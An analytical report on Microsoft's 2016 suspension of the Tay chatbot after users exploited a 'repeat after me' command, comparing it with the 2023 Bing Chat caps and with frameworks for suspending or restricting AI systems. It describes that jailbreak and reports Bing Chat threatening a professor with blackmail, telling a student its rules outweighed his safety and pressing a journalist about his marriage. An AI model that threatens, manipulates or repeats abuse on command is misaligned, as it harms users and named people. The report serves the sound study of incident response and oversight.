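# Microsoft's 2016 suspension of Tay as a precedent for pulling, repairing and relaunching an AI product

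## What happened to Tay in 2016

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Within hours users had got it to post racist, antisemitic and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline about 16 hours after the launch. On 25 March Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, apologised and set out when the company would consider bringing the bot back. Five days later Microsoft accidentally switched Tay back on and had to switch it off again. Tay never returned as a public product.

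Tay was what is now called a deployed system, meaning an AI model and the product through which the public uses it, including its filters and instructions. A developer whose deployed system goes wrong in public faces roughly the same questions Microsoft faced that week: whether to switch it off, how much that will fix, how to apologise, and what must be true before relaunching it.

Microsoft's handling of Tay is a precedent only in a loose sense. Unlike a common-law ruling, which later courts must follow or at least consider, it binds nobody, including Microsoft. But other developers can copy it, people arguing about a new case can cite it, and journalists or regulators can compare a new case with it. For example, when the Chinese company Tencent removed two chatbots from its messaging service in August 2017, one of them Microsoft's, Fortune (2017) reminded readers that Tay had been removed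 the year before. Tay is also Incident 6 in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, and an early example in O'Reilly's *Chatbots Breaking Bad*, the first chapter of a security handbook for developers. All three focus on Tay's failure rather than on Microsoft's handling of it, which is the part another company could copy.

### XiaoIce

Before Tay, Microsoft had a related chatbot in China called XiaoIce (also written Xiaobing, "little ice"), a companion with the persona of a teenage girl. Microsoft launched it in May 2014, according to *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018), a paper by Microsoft staff.

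XiaoIce's first weeks went badly. Microsoft put 100,000 copies of the bot on WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, and Tencent deleted almost all of them three days after Microsoft had registered them, according to the South China Morning Post's *WeChat, Microsoft trade fire over 'killing' of chatbot*. Tencent alleged that XiaoIce collected users' personal details, which Microsoft denied. Tencent also published screenshots of what it called "lewd language", according to a later South China Morning Post article. In late June XiaoIce reappeared on Weibo, a Chinese counterpart of Twitter, with new rules meant to stop it spamming strangers. It would reply only to friends and followers, only where someone had tagged it, and not much faster than a human being. The rules did little, because users tagged it constantly. Global Voices' *Meet Xiaobing* (2014) describes a post in which the head of a Chinese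 software company complained about the bot; XiaoIce had written about a third of the more than 64,000 comments underneath. So a Microsoft chatbot had already been removed and relaunched before Tay existed, though Tencent had removed it rather than Microsoft.

XiaoIce was a success by early 2016. Two weeks before Tay's launch, *How a Microsoft Research Project Captured the Hearts of Millions* (Vanian, 2016) reported that it had 40 million followers on Weibo and that 15 million of them chatted with it. It is doubtful that this could tell Microsoft much about Twitter, because large numbers of friendly users are poor evidence of how hostile ones will behave. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) pointed out that XiaoIce drew its language from a heavily censored web, where the authorities would probably have shut down anyone who tried to troll it.

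### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft's research and Bing teams built Tay for Americans aged 18 to 24 and released it on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. Microsoft said on its website, quoted by Snopes (2016), that Tay's language came mainly from anonymised public data, along with material from a staff that included improvisational comedians. The company also told users there that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Tay could tell jokes, play games and comment on photographs. Its first tweet, on the morning of 23 March, was an elongated "hello world".

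Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a blog, gives the most detailed timeline of the abuse, based on threads from 4chan, an anonymous message board whose users like to provoke the public. A thread about Tay opened there at 11:00. For almost six hours, users amused themselves by sending the bot abuse more or less at random, which in the author's judgement had no lasting effect. Then, at about 16:50, a Twitter user discovered by chance that Tay would repeat whatever came after the words "repeat after me". Within five minutes, another user had posted instructions on 4chan.

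Tay went on to post Holocaust denial, praise of Hitler, calls for genocide and a sexual insult aimed at Zoe Quinn, a game designer who was already a target of online harassment. It could also circle a face in a photograph and add a caption, and users exploited this feature by sending it pictures of Hitler.

Tay seems to have had some safeguards, meaning measures to stop harmful use or output, such as a filter on certain words, although several commentators concluded that Microsoft had released it without any. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* cites sources at Microsoft who said Tay had some filters for vulgarity and the like, and the 4chan timeline includes a rule-based reply on Gamergate, the harassment campaign against women in video games. BuzzFeed News also reproduced an exchange in which a user tried to draw an antisemitic remark out of Tay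 and got a reply that avoided the subject. The same user then turned to "repeat after me". Engineers would now call that a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. It took no technical skill, and anyone who saw it work could do it too.

Just past midnight Tay posted "c u soon humans need sleep now so many conversations today thx" and stopped tweeting. By the morning of 24 March Microsoft was deleting the worst tweets, but users had already saved many as screenshots, and Fortune (2016) printed some. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) put the total at more than 96,000 tweets, which comes to about 100 a minute over 16 hours. No team of people could have read them before they were posted. Neff and Nagy (2016), in *Talking to Bots*, a peer-reviewed study of how Twitter users reacted, give a lower figure of about 93,000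 for the end of April. The deletions might explain the difference, but Neff and Nagy do not discuss it.

### Where the offensive posts came from

Many of Tay's posts were copied from users, who typed "repeat after me" and a sentence, which Tay then posted under its own name. The Verge's reporter searched Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were produced this way. Business Insider's *Microsoft is deleting its AI chatbot's incredibly racist tweets* attributes some of the offensive posts, but not all, to the same copying.

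The rest were replies that nobody had dictated to Tay. When someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". A journalist teased the bot for failing to answer a question on pop singers and received a line about Taylor Swift and rape. The journalist wrote in MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) that this happened "without doing much to provoke her". The Verge found that within the same 15 hours Tay had called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" and had also professed to love it.

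Abusive users may have caused these replies by retraining Tay, but Microsoft never published the facts that would establish this. According to this explanation, which is the usual one and which BuzzFeed News gave the week it happened, users' messages changed the model, which from then on produced abuse for everybody. Outsiders do not know how Tay chose its replies, whether new messages altered the model or a store of sentences it drew on, how quickly any such change took effect, or whether anything one user typed could reach another.

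The best evidence for retraining is Microsoft's own language, but it is limited. On its website, Microsoft promised a bot that got smarter with conversation, and its first press statement contained the phrase "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". The sentence on the website also offered each user a more personal experience, which a bot could provide by storing information about individuals without changing its behaviour towards anyone else. The press statement was a few lines long and came out within hours of the shutdown.

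Exploring Possibility Space at first claimed that the "repeat after me" sentences had entered Tay's language system and resurfaced in later conversations, but withdrew the claim the same day after a search for examples found none. It interpreted the Gervais reply as an ordinary blunder by a program that assembles sentences from a large body of text. In this account, Tay had linked Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism and attached them to the wrong man. The explanation is informed guesswork, as the author admitted having no access to Tay's code.

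Another explanation is possible. Neff and Nagy report that Tay used the technology behind XiaoIce, which stores past conversations, searches them for situations like the present one and ranks the possible answers. A program of that kind can post a vile sentence without any retraining, simply because somebody once wrote something like it in the stored data. This would also explain why Tay could contradict itself on feminism in an afternoon, since different people wrote the sentences it was drawing on. Only Microsoft could say whether the store took in new tweets during those 16 hours.

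Later retellings have mostly dropped the uncertainty. A case study from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, states as fact that Tay's algorithms began to learn from the attack and repeated the language to innocent users, according to a copy at PromptRiskDB. Another security catalogue, in a copy hosted by Hack Liberty, says Tay used conversations as training data and cites only Lee's post of 25 March. The closest Lee came to saying this was that Microsoft had expected the AI "to get better and better" through more interaction, which could mean either that the conversations themselves would change Tay or that engineers would change it after studying them.

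### Microsoft's statements and Lee's post

Microsoft issued two short statements on 24 March. In the first, which The Verge carried, it described Tay as a machine learning project whose inappropriate responses reflected the kinds of interaction some people were having with it, and announced "some adjustments". In a later version, which KIRO 7 printed in full, Microsoft replaced the remark about learning with a reference to "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills" and confirmed that it had taken Tay offline.

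Not everyone blamed only the users. Quinn tweeted that designers who don't ask how their product could be used to hurt people have failed at their job. Neff and Nagy collected 1,000 tweets about Tay, each from a different user, and found two broad themes. Some people saw the bot as a victim that had merely reflected human nastiness, while others saw it as a threat and an early sign of technology getting out of control.

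The company's fullest account that week was Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction*, the blog post that Lee published on 25 March. It opened with the apology. Microsoft was "deeply sorry for the unintended offensive and hurtful tweets", which did not represent what the company stood for or how it had designed Tay. Then came the condition for bringing the bot back, and after that some history. "Some 40 million people" were using XiaoIce in China, Lee wrote, and this great experience had led Microsoft to wonder whether a similar AI would captivate people in a radically different culture. (The figure matches Vanian's count of followers, of whom well under half chatted with the bot. Lee did not mention the removal from WeChat.)

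Lee wrote that before launch the team had implemented a lot of filtering, run extensive studies with diverse groups of users and stress-tested Tay under a variety of conditions. Once the team was comfortable with the results, it wanted Tay to improve through conversations with a much larger group, and Lee described Twitter as the logical place to find one.

Lee said little about the cause. He wrote that in the first 24 hours "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" had exploited a vulnerability, and that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". Vanian noticed at the time that Lee did not explain the oversight, and the post does not contain the words "repeat after me". The blogger who had traced the 4chan threads thought Lee had misdiagnosed the problem. In the blogger's view, the company had not only tested too little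 against trolls but had also missed "repeat after me", which was probably a leftover developer's command that routine quality checks should have found and removed.

Lee then accepted "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time" and reported that work on the specific vulnerability was under way. He ended by arguing that the challenges of such research are as much social as technical, that no developer can predict every misuse without learning from mistakes, and that getting AI right requires repeated trials with many people, often in public, without offending anyone. Public trials and avoiding offense are conflicting aims, and Lee proposed to handle them by proceeding cautiously, in small steps.

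People often misquote Lee's condition for reviving Tay. He wrote that Microsoft would aim to do so "only when we are confident we can better anticipate malicious intent that conflicts with ...". Vanian reported the same day that Tay would eventually return, once Microsoft could better anticipate such intent. This turns a conditional aim into a promise and omits the word "confident". Neff and Nagy, relying on a news report, write that Microsoft was working to make Tay safe again and immune to bad behaviour, which is a much higher standard than Lee set.

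### The accidental return

On the morning of Wednesday 30 March, Tay's account began posting again. The bot seemed to be stuck in a loop, replying to itself and to several other accounts. According to Meyer (2016), in *Microsoft's Tay 'AI' Bot Returns, Disastrously*, it sent the message "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second, taking over the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Another tweet was about smoking cannabis in front of the police. MacSurfer's *Microsoft's Tay AI chatbot wakes up, starts tweeting like crazy* estimates that the burst lasted about 15 minutes. The account then became private.

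Microsoft said that "as part of testing, she was inadvertently activated on Twitter for a brief period", according to a Reuters report published in The Star as *Microsoft's artificial intelligence 'chatbot' messes up again on Twitter* (2016). The company added that Tay remained offline while it made adjustments. Nobody has shown that trolls contributed to this second failure. The version Microsoft was using to test its repairs could evidently still post to the live account, five days after Lee had told the public that Tay was offline.

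Snopes noted that by 31 March outsiders could no longer see any of Tay's tweets. Microsoft never announced that it had met Lee's condition, and the chatbot it released that December had a different name, Zo.

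## What it means to suspend an AI system, and when it is warranted

Suspending a deployed system means making it, or one of its features, unavailable with a stated or implied intention to bring it back. Microsoft did this to Tay on 24 March 2016. A developer can instead restrict the system, keeping it running but limiting who may use it, how much, or for what. Microsoft did so in 2023 when it capped the length of conversations with a later chatbot, Bing Chat. A developer can also roll the system back to an earlier version so that users keep a service, as OpenAI did in April 2025 after an update had made its GPT-4o model flatter users. Or it can retire the system, removing it with no intention to bring it back. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) mentions OpenAI's detector of AI-written text, which the company took offline because of its low accuracy.

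On the day of a shutdown, suspension and retirement look the same from outside, because they differ only in whether the developer intends to bring the system back. That intention can change, as it did with Tay. Microsoft suspended Tay in March 2016, and the suspension became a retirement at some later point that Microsoft never announced.

Suspensions of AI systems are hard to count. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) sorted the reported responses to AI incidents, starting from 9,705 entries in three public databases. They put temporary suspension, permanent withdrawal and the removal of a single feature into one subcategory, and gave any later restoration a separate label. They also relied on one news article per entry and recorded what companies reportedly did, without checking whether it helped. So even the largest collection of cases can't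 be used to determine whether suspension works better than restriction.

Whether a measure counts as a suspension or a limit on access can depend on which users are considered. When OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in 2023, users there lost the whole service while users elsewhere kept it. Popchanovska and colleagues class the block as a limit on access, though a user in Italy would have called it a suspension.

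Rollback is the least disruptive of the stronger measures, but it needs an earlier version that worked. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that engineers used it in 15.2% of incidents, typically where a recent change to code or settings had caused the fault. Tay was a day old, and Microsoft had no earlier public version to restore. The most similar product, XiaoIce, was a Chinese-language chatbot.

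### The "deployment corrections" framework

O'Brien and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, still give the fullest account of what a developer can do between ignoring a problem and switching everything off. They write about catastrophes on the scale of several million deaths or severe disruption to the global order, and cite Tay only in a footnote, as evidence that companies do sometimes shut models down. Their measures apply just as well to smaller failures. The table lists the five categories of measures. The right-hand column, which applies each category to Tay, is this report's addition.

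| Category | Examples | What it could have meant for Tay |
|---|---|---|
| User-based restrictions | Block certain users, or admit only approved ones | Ignore accounts that fed Tay abuse |
| Access frequency limits | Cap the number of prompts, users or applications | Slow Tay from about 100 tweets a minute to a number staff could read |
| Capability or feature restrictions | Filter outputs, reset sessions, remove a dangerous capability | Disable "repeat after me" and the photo captions |
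| Use case restrictions | Forbid high-stakes uses, limit access to other tools | Take Tay off Twitter but leave it on Kik and GroupMe |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, cut the power, destroy it, or bar its return until an independent review | Take Tay offline |

Shutdown here covers both suspension and retirement. Rollback has no category of its own and appears mainly as a fallback, an older or more limited system that serves users while the main one is unavailable. All five categories depend on the developer controlling access to the model. Once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can run a copy, and the company can no longer enforce most of the measures in the table.

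O'Brien and colleagues borrow their procedure from cybersecurity and divide it into four stages. Most of the work is in the preparation stage, when the developer imagines what could go wrong, decides what evidence would trigger which measure, arranges fallbacks with customers who could be harmed by losing the service, and decides who may give the order. In one example, the trigger is proof that somebody has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The company then calls an emergency meeting, keeps the model available only to safety-critical customers, and moves everyone else to the previous generation until it has fixed the problem.

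They also consider letting many people stop the system, just as any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to halt the line. In a hypothetical scenario, the system shuts down temporarily and automatically once users mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. The head of the security team later orders a full shutdown before dawn, while the chief executive is asleep.

In the next stage, monitoring, staff and software watch for the triggers and sort real incidents from false alarms. During execution, the developer first contains the harm, as Microsoft did by taking Tay offline, and then fixes its cause. Blocking the account of someone designing a pathogen takes a moment, but removing the model's ability to help others do the same may take weeks of work and testing. The last stage, recovery, includes deciding whether to bring the system back at all, preferably after outsiders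 have tested the repair. O'Brien and colleagues want an "extremely high bar" for relaunching a model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe.

They suggest a low threshold for mild measures such as filtering and a high one for shutdown, because needless shutdowns hurt users and the company, and staff learn to ignore alarms that are often false.

Later work has mostly adopted this framework without testing it. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) reproduces it as one layer in a larger set of defences, and *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) lists its triggers and response plans among measures against large-scale risks. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) adds that O'Brien and colleagues treat suspension as a matter of company procedure and leave the engineering questions open. Nobody has worked out how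 to shut down a model without breaking the services built on it. Researchers also need old models to stay available and unchanged to repeat one another's experiments.

Some companies have since put similar language into their safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the policy of the chipmaker NVIDIA, which allows for rolling a model back or discontinuing it "if significant misuse risks emerge during production". The quoted passage gives no test for "significant", the word the decision would depend on. By July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) was still calling for standard playbooks on when to cut off access or roll a model back. Two months later, *Beyond Training* (2026) looked for vendors with documented procedures for slowing, suspending, phasing out and terminating their services, and found four, each with only some of these procedures.

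### The case for switching Tay off

Microsoft had no such playbook in 2016, or none that it has published. The case for pulling Tay at once can still be put as an argument with four premises:

1. Tay was still doing harm.
2. Nobody yet understood why.
3. Microsoft knew of no narrower measure that would work.
4. Users would lose little if Tay went away.

If all four are true, suspension looks like the right choice. Each is open to challenge, though.

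If Tay had stayed online, the next day would probably have been worse. It was posting about 100 tweets a minute, instructions for abusing it had been on 4chan since late afternoon, and more people were about to read about it in the morning. The best objection to this claim of continuing harm is that most of the damage was beyond Microsoft's control by midnight, because users had screenshots, newspapers were about to print them, and switching Tay off would not recall any of it. This is true, but it concerns only the harm already done.

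Anyone reading the 4chan thread could see part of the cause, which was that Tay repeated whatever followed "repeat after me". Microsoft's engineers could presumably have removed that command in an afternoon. But the command did not explain the remarks about Ricky Gervais and Taylor Swift, which nobody had dictated. Within a day, Microsoft went from saying that the bot was learning to blaming a coordinated attack. The company may have known more than it published, but on the public evidence it had a good explanation for only some of the posts.

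A developer also does not need to know the cause of a harm to keep the system running, as long as it can reliably stop the harm while it investigates. This premise therefore mainly supports the next one. Without knowing why Tay produced the replies that users had not dictated, Microsoft could not be sure that any partial measure would stop them.

The premise about narrower measures is the easiest to challenge. The table above lists several that Microsoft could have tried, and nothing suggests that it tried any. Some look weak. Blocking abusive accounts does little against people who can open new ones, and limiting when Tay could reply looks unreliable because XiaoIce had flooded conversations on Weibo even under such limits. Moving Tay to private chats on Kik and GroupMe looks better, since a vile reply there would have reached one person or a small group instead of appearing publicly on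 Twitter.

Microsoft "knew of" no narrower measure partly because it had not prepared one, and a developer could always satisfy this premise by failing to plan. That does not make the suspension wrong, because Microsoft had to act that night on what it knew. But the need for a suspension can be a sign of poor preparation, and the argument excuses the decision to suspend Tay on 24 March better than it excuses the launch the day before.

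Users lost little entertainment when Microsoft suspended Tay. It had existed for 16 hours, and O'Brien and colleagues note that nobody had had time to build anything that depended on it. The serious objection to the suspension is Peter Lee's argument that getting AI right often takes trials in public. If he was right, the suspension also hurt future users, because it stopped the trial that was supposed to make Tay better.

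Lee's point is a good argument for holding public trials, but a weaker one for keeping Tay running that night. By then much of what Tay received came from people trying to break it, and Microsoft already had some 96,000 tweets to study. Lee evidently saw no contradiction, as he made the argument the day after Microsoft switched Tay off. But he was right that the company could lose a lot if the suspension lasted. Apart from the accidental burst of tweets on 30 March, Tay never came back, so Microsoft lost whatever it might have learned from running Tay on Twitter again with better protections.

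With these qualifications the argument holds. It depends heavily on Tay being new and trivial, and on the lack of a tested alternative.

### A rule for choosing between restriction and suspension

How good a narrower measure is, and how much users would lose, are matters of degree, and a simple formula shows how they trade off. Let *h* be the harm per hour that the system does if the developer leaves it alone. Let *r* be the share of that harm that a restriction would remove, and *c* the extra hourly loss to users from full suspension, on top of whatever the restriction would cost them. A restricted system goes on doing (1 − *r*)*h* of harm every hour. A suspended system does none, but costs users a further *c*. The developer should therefore suspend when

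(1 − *r*)*h* > *c*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot does 100 units of harm an hour and that users would lose 10 more units an hour from a full suspension than from a filter. A filter that removes 60% of the harm leaves 40 units, which is more than 10, so the developer should suspend the chatbot. A filter that removes 95% leaves only 5, so the developer should use the filter. The break-even point is *r* = 1 − *c*/*h*, where *h* is the hourly harm and *c* is the users' extra hourly loss from suspension, or 90% in this case. The less users need the system, the more harm the filter has to remove, so if they would lose only 1 extra unit an hour, as might be true of a day-old novelty, it would have to remove 99%.

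The formula requires putting insults and lost convenience on the same scale, which no one knows how to do precisely. It also leaves out the developer's lost revenue. O'Brien and colleagues still expect companies to consider revenue, reputation and the risk of losing customers to a less careful competitor, so companies will tend to act as if *c* were larger than it is.

Developers rarely know *r*. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that engineers think their filter will most likely remove 95% of the harm, but there is a 30% chance that users find a way round it and it removes only 20%. In the most likely case, the filter leaves 5 units of harm and is the better choice. But on average it leaves 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 80 = 27.5 units, and suspension is clearly better. Only the average matters in this formula, so uncertainty that was equally likely to be good or bad news would change nothing. But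 a restriction cannot remove more than 100% of the harm, so when the best guess is already high, most surprises are bad. Abusive users make this worse because they look for gaps.

Suspension can also give the developer time to test whether the filter works. With the same numbers over 100 hours, using the filter without ever testing it leads to an average loss of 2,750 units, and suspending the system throughout leads to a loss of 1,000. If the developer suspends the system for five hours, tests the filter, and then either relaunches with it or stays offline depending on the result, the average loss falls to about 670.

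This only works if private tests can show whether the filter holds. If only real users can show that, the developer learns nothing from the five hours offline. It would do better to run the filtered system in public, watch it closely for five hours, and switch it off if the filter fails, at an average cost of 755. So uncertainty favours suspension when the developer can resolve it offline. Otherwise it may favour a short, closely watched restriction, and Lee's argument is strongest in that case.

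The formula is hard to apply to rare and very large harms. Suppose a system does 20 units of ordinary harm an hour, and suspending it would do users 50 units of harm an hour. The developer should keep it running. Now suppose the system also has a small chance of causing a catastrophe worth 10 million units, which no available restriction would prevent. If the chance is one in 10,000 each hour, it adds 1,000 units to the expected hourly harm, and the developer should suspend the system at once. If it is one in 10 million, it adds one unit, and the developer should still keep the system running. Experience will not settle which figure is right, because even at the higher one, the system would have about a 90% chance of running for six weeks without a catastrophe. The decision therefore depends almost entirely on a guess, and a developer with money at stake can choose the guess that favors keeping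 the system running.

A developer that suspended its systems whenever anyone could imagine a disaster would never run anything. The usual solution is to name certain kinds of evidence in advance and agree to act on them however much it inconveniences users, as O'Brien and colleagues do in the pathogen example. This still involves guesswork, but the company has to do it before it has a product to protect.

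### Bing Chat in February 2023

Seven years after Tay, Microsoft again had to decide whether to suspend a chatbot, and this time it left the system running. On 7 February 2023 it opened a limited preview of Bing Chat, a chatbot in its search engine, built on an OpenAI model. Within days users were publishing alarming conversations. The chatbot, which sometimes used its internal code name, Sydney, told a student who had revealed its hidden instructions that its rules mattered more than not harming him. It threatened a philosophy professor with blackmail. It also declared its love for Kevin Roose, a New York Times journalist, during a two-hour conversation and insisted that he did not love his wife.

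Microsoft's first public diagnosis, in a 15 February post on the first week of testing titled *The new Bing & Edge*, was mild. The company reported that 71% of users' ratings of the AI-powered answers were positive. It acknowledged that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside "our designed tone". Microsoft suspected that long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model tended to copy the tone of the person typing. The company also repeated almost exactly Lee's argument that it had to build the product in the open, because "this can't be done solely in the lab".

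Two days later, Microsoft announced in another post that it was limiting users to five turns per session and 50 per day, with each turn consisting of one question and one reply. After five turns, the user had to start a new topic, and the model restarted with no record of the conversation. In O'Brien and colleagues' terms, this combined a session reset with a limit on access frequency. They later cited Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, as saying that preparation had helped the company repair the chatbot without much red tape.

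The caps on Bing Chat matched a pattern Microsoft had observed, unlike anything the company could have done to Tay that night. If the trouble usually started after 15 questions, stopping at five should have prevented most of it. The harm also differed because Tay broadcast its replies, while Bing Chat addressed one user at a time, who could close the window, although some of its threats and accusations did concern named people. Users were also losing a tool they had started to rely on, at least for searching, and many complained about the caps. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* describes a backlash on social media.

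Still, the case for suspension was stronger than this suggests. Bing Chat was ten days old and open only to invited testers, who could all still use ordinary Bing. The extra loss from a week's suspension would have been small, and when *c* is small, *r* must be high. For instance, if the loss was worth a tenth of the harm, the caps had to remove 90% of the harm.

Nobody outside Microsoft knows whether the caps worked. In its posts that month, the company gave no count of hostile replies before and after. Its figures concern convenience and show that most people found their answer within five turns, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The 1% figure does not show how many people the new limit would cut off, because 50 messages is far beyond that limit. Length may not have been the whole problem. The student had only asked what the chatbot thought of him, which is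 unlikely to take 15 questions. The caps also could not fix the errors that Fortune (2023) listed the same week, such as wrong answers about the current year and faulty financial calculations.

On 21 February Microsoft raised the limits to six turns per chat and 60 chats a day, and said it had acted on "a handful of cases". It added that internal testing would not typically find long, intricate sessions. That is partly a fair defence of keeping the system running, because Microsoft would have learned little about how long conversations go wrong if it had suspended Bing Chat. It is less convincing as an account of what Microsoft could have known, because a user had apparently posted a hostile exchange with Sydney on Microsoft's own support forum in November 2022, during earlier tests in India.

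Microsoft then loosened the caps in steps. By 1 June they allowed 30 turns per conversation and 300 per day, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*. This was a sensible way to learn *r* in public, because the company could have tightened the caps again if a step had gone badly.

On balance, Microsoft's limit on the length of Bing Chat conversations was defensible, mainly because it was based on an observed pattern and Microsoft could monitor the results. It would have been easier to defend if Microsoft had imposed it on 15 February, when it first described the pattern, instead of two days later. The comparison with Tay also shows how important it is to have something specific to adjust. Microsoft could shorten Bing Chat conversations and had reason to expect an improvement, but it had found no comparable adjustment for Tay.

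### Fixing a threshold in advance: the jailbreak criteria

Both decisions were improvised under pressure, with the press watching. In mid-2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, proposed a way to settle part of the question in advance, for jailbreaks. It did so after a US government order led it to suspend its model Claude Fable 5 for nearly three weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) complained that developers had no agreed way to decide which jailbreaks were urgent, and that governments had none for deciding when to act. The company was drafting a shared method with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

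The draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. It scores high if even experts would work much faster with it.
- **Breadth** is the number of different attacks for which the same technique works.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
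- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets the full score.

In a follow-up post, Anthropic turned these into a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Assessors add up the four scores to get a level, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. They may raise the level, for example if no fix is available soon or if the jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, but they may not lower it. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

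Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in common logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then would have scored high because no other tool could find it, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

The criteria fit the formula above fairly well. Capability gain and breadth measure how large *h* could become, while ease of weaponisation and discoverability measure how soon. The provision for jailbreaks without a fix covers the case where *r* is low. The scale omits *c*, the loss to users. That is reasonable for a measure of severity, but it means a score alone is not enough to decide whether to suspend.

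Scoring a jailbreak by what it adds to existing tools is also debatable. The method has some logic, since blocking one route achieves little if attackers have others. But if two companies sell equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, each can score a jailbreak of its own model at zero because the other model offers attackers the same help. Anthropic also had an interest in this method, as it had just argued that the jailbreak behind its own suspension gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models.

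Anthropic designed the scale for cyberattacks and offers it only for them, so it fits Tay poorly. The "repeat after me" exploit would have scored highest for ease and discoverability, because it took no skill and was on 4chan within five minutes. But its capability gain would have been zero, because anybody can type an insult without help, so it would have been rated CJS-0. A developer that wanted a threshold for a chatbot abusing people in public would need different criteria, based on what the system does to its audience rather than how much it helps an attacker.

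Adding up the scores can also hide important differences between techniques. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), which is about how researchers measure the success of attacks, warns that combining several factors into one number can hide what each contributes, and recommends reporting them separately. The same applies here, because a technique that gives experts a dangerous new ability but is narrow and secret could get the same total as a mild one that is broad, easy and public, even though the two call for different responses. An assessor who notices the dangerous technique can raise its score.

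A threshold for suspension is also useless if nobody reports the problems that would cross it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that researchers who find jailbreaks still have no safe and reliable way to tell the companies. They published in August, after Anthropic opened a reporting programme for Fable 5 and promised round-the-clock monitoring of its main reporting channels.

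The idea has spread anyway. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* called Anthropic's announcement one of the year's more consequential posts on AI safety and noted that the idea was modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, proposed its own CVSS-style rating (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). It grades jailbreaks on capability gain, scope and ease of use.

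Anthropic's draft sets no severity level at which a developer should take a model offline. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastating effect on power grids or banks, the company promises to "immediately begin deploying preliminary mitigations" once it has confirmed the severity. That could mean suspending the model or adding another filter.

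## What a suspension can and cannot undo

A developer that is unsure how serious a fault is may suspend the system anyway, because suspension seems a low-risk precaution when the developer can always switch the system back on. However easy the system is to restart, it may already have done damage that nobody can repair. People use the word "reversible" both for whether a system can be restarted and for whether its damage can be repaired.

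Bergen (2015), in *Reversible Experiments*, a philosophical paper about burying nuclear waste, calls a technology reversible only if people can stop its further development and use, and can also undo its undesirable consequences. Hofbauer (2022) applies nearly the same definition to a proposal for cooling the planet with particles in the upper atmosphere, and argues that keeping such a choice reversible is morally prudent while its consequences are uncertain. Both conditions are about getting rid of a technology. A developer that suspends an AI system usually wants it back, which makes four questions:

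1. Can the developer switch the service off?
2. Can it return the system to a known earlier state?
3. Can anyone undo the system's effects on people and on other systems?
4. Can the developer lift the suspension without lasting loss?

What a suspension can undo is a matter of degree and can change with time. Bergen notes that operators can in principle retrieve nuclear waste from a repository until they close it, but that each package they seal in place makes retrieval harder.

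### The four questions applied to Tay

Microsoft ran Tay itself, so it could switch the bot off without anyone's help. However, the bot's accidental return on 30 March showed that the company had not disconnected it completely.

Microsoft could presumably also have restored the version it launched on the morning of 23 March, but that version already followed the "repeat after me" command. Restoring it would have helped only if users had retrained the bot, which is unsettled. If they had, restoring it would have erased what they taught it, though they could have taught it again. If Tay was only copying users and drawing on sentences it had contained since launch, the launch version was as bad as the one Microsoft switched off.

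Tay's effects on people were much harder to undo, because Microsoft could delete the offensive posts but not the screenshots. Deleting the posts still had some value, since people who looked up the account no longer found abuse there. *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) reports that Zoe Quinn, a game designer whom Tay had insulted, posted a screenshot. Quinn wanted the public to see what the bot had written, so deleting every copy would have destroyed a victim's evidence, and Quinn would still have read the insult.

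Tay's name was probably what kept Microsoft from lifting the suspension, since nothing technical prevented it. A relaunched Tay would still have been known as the bot that praised Hitler, and as it stayed offline, the screenshots increasingly became all that most people knew of it.

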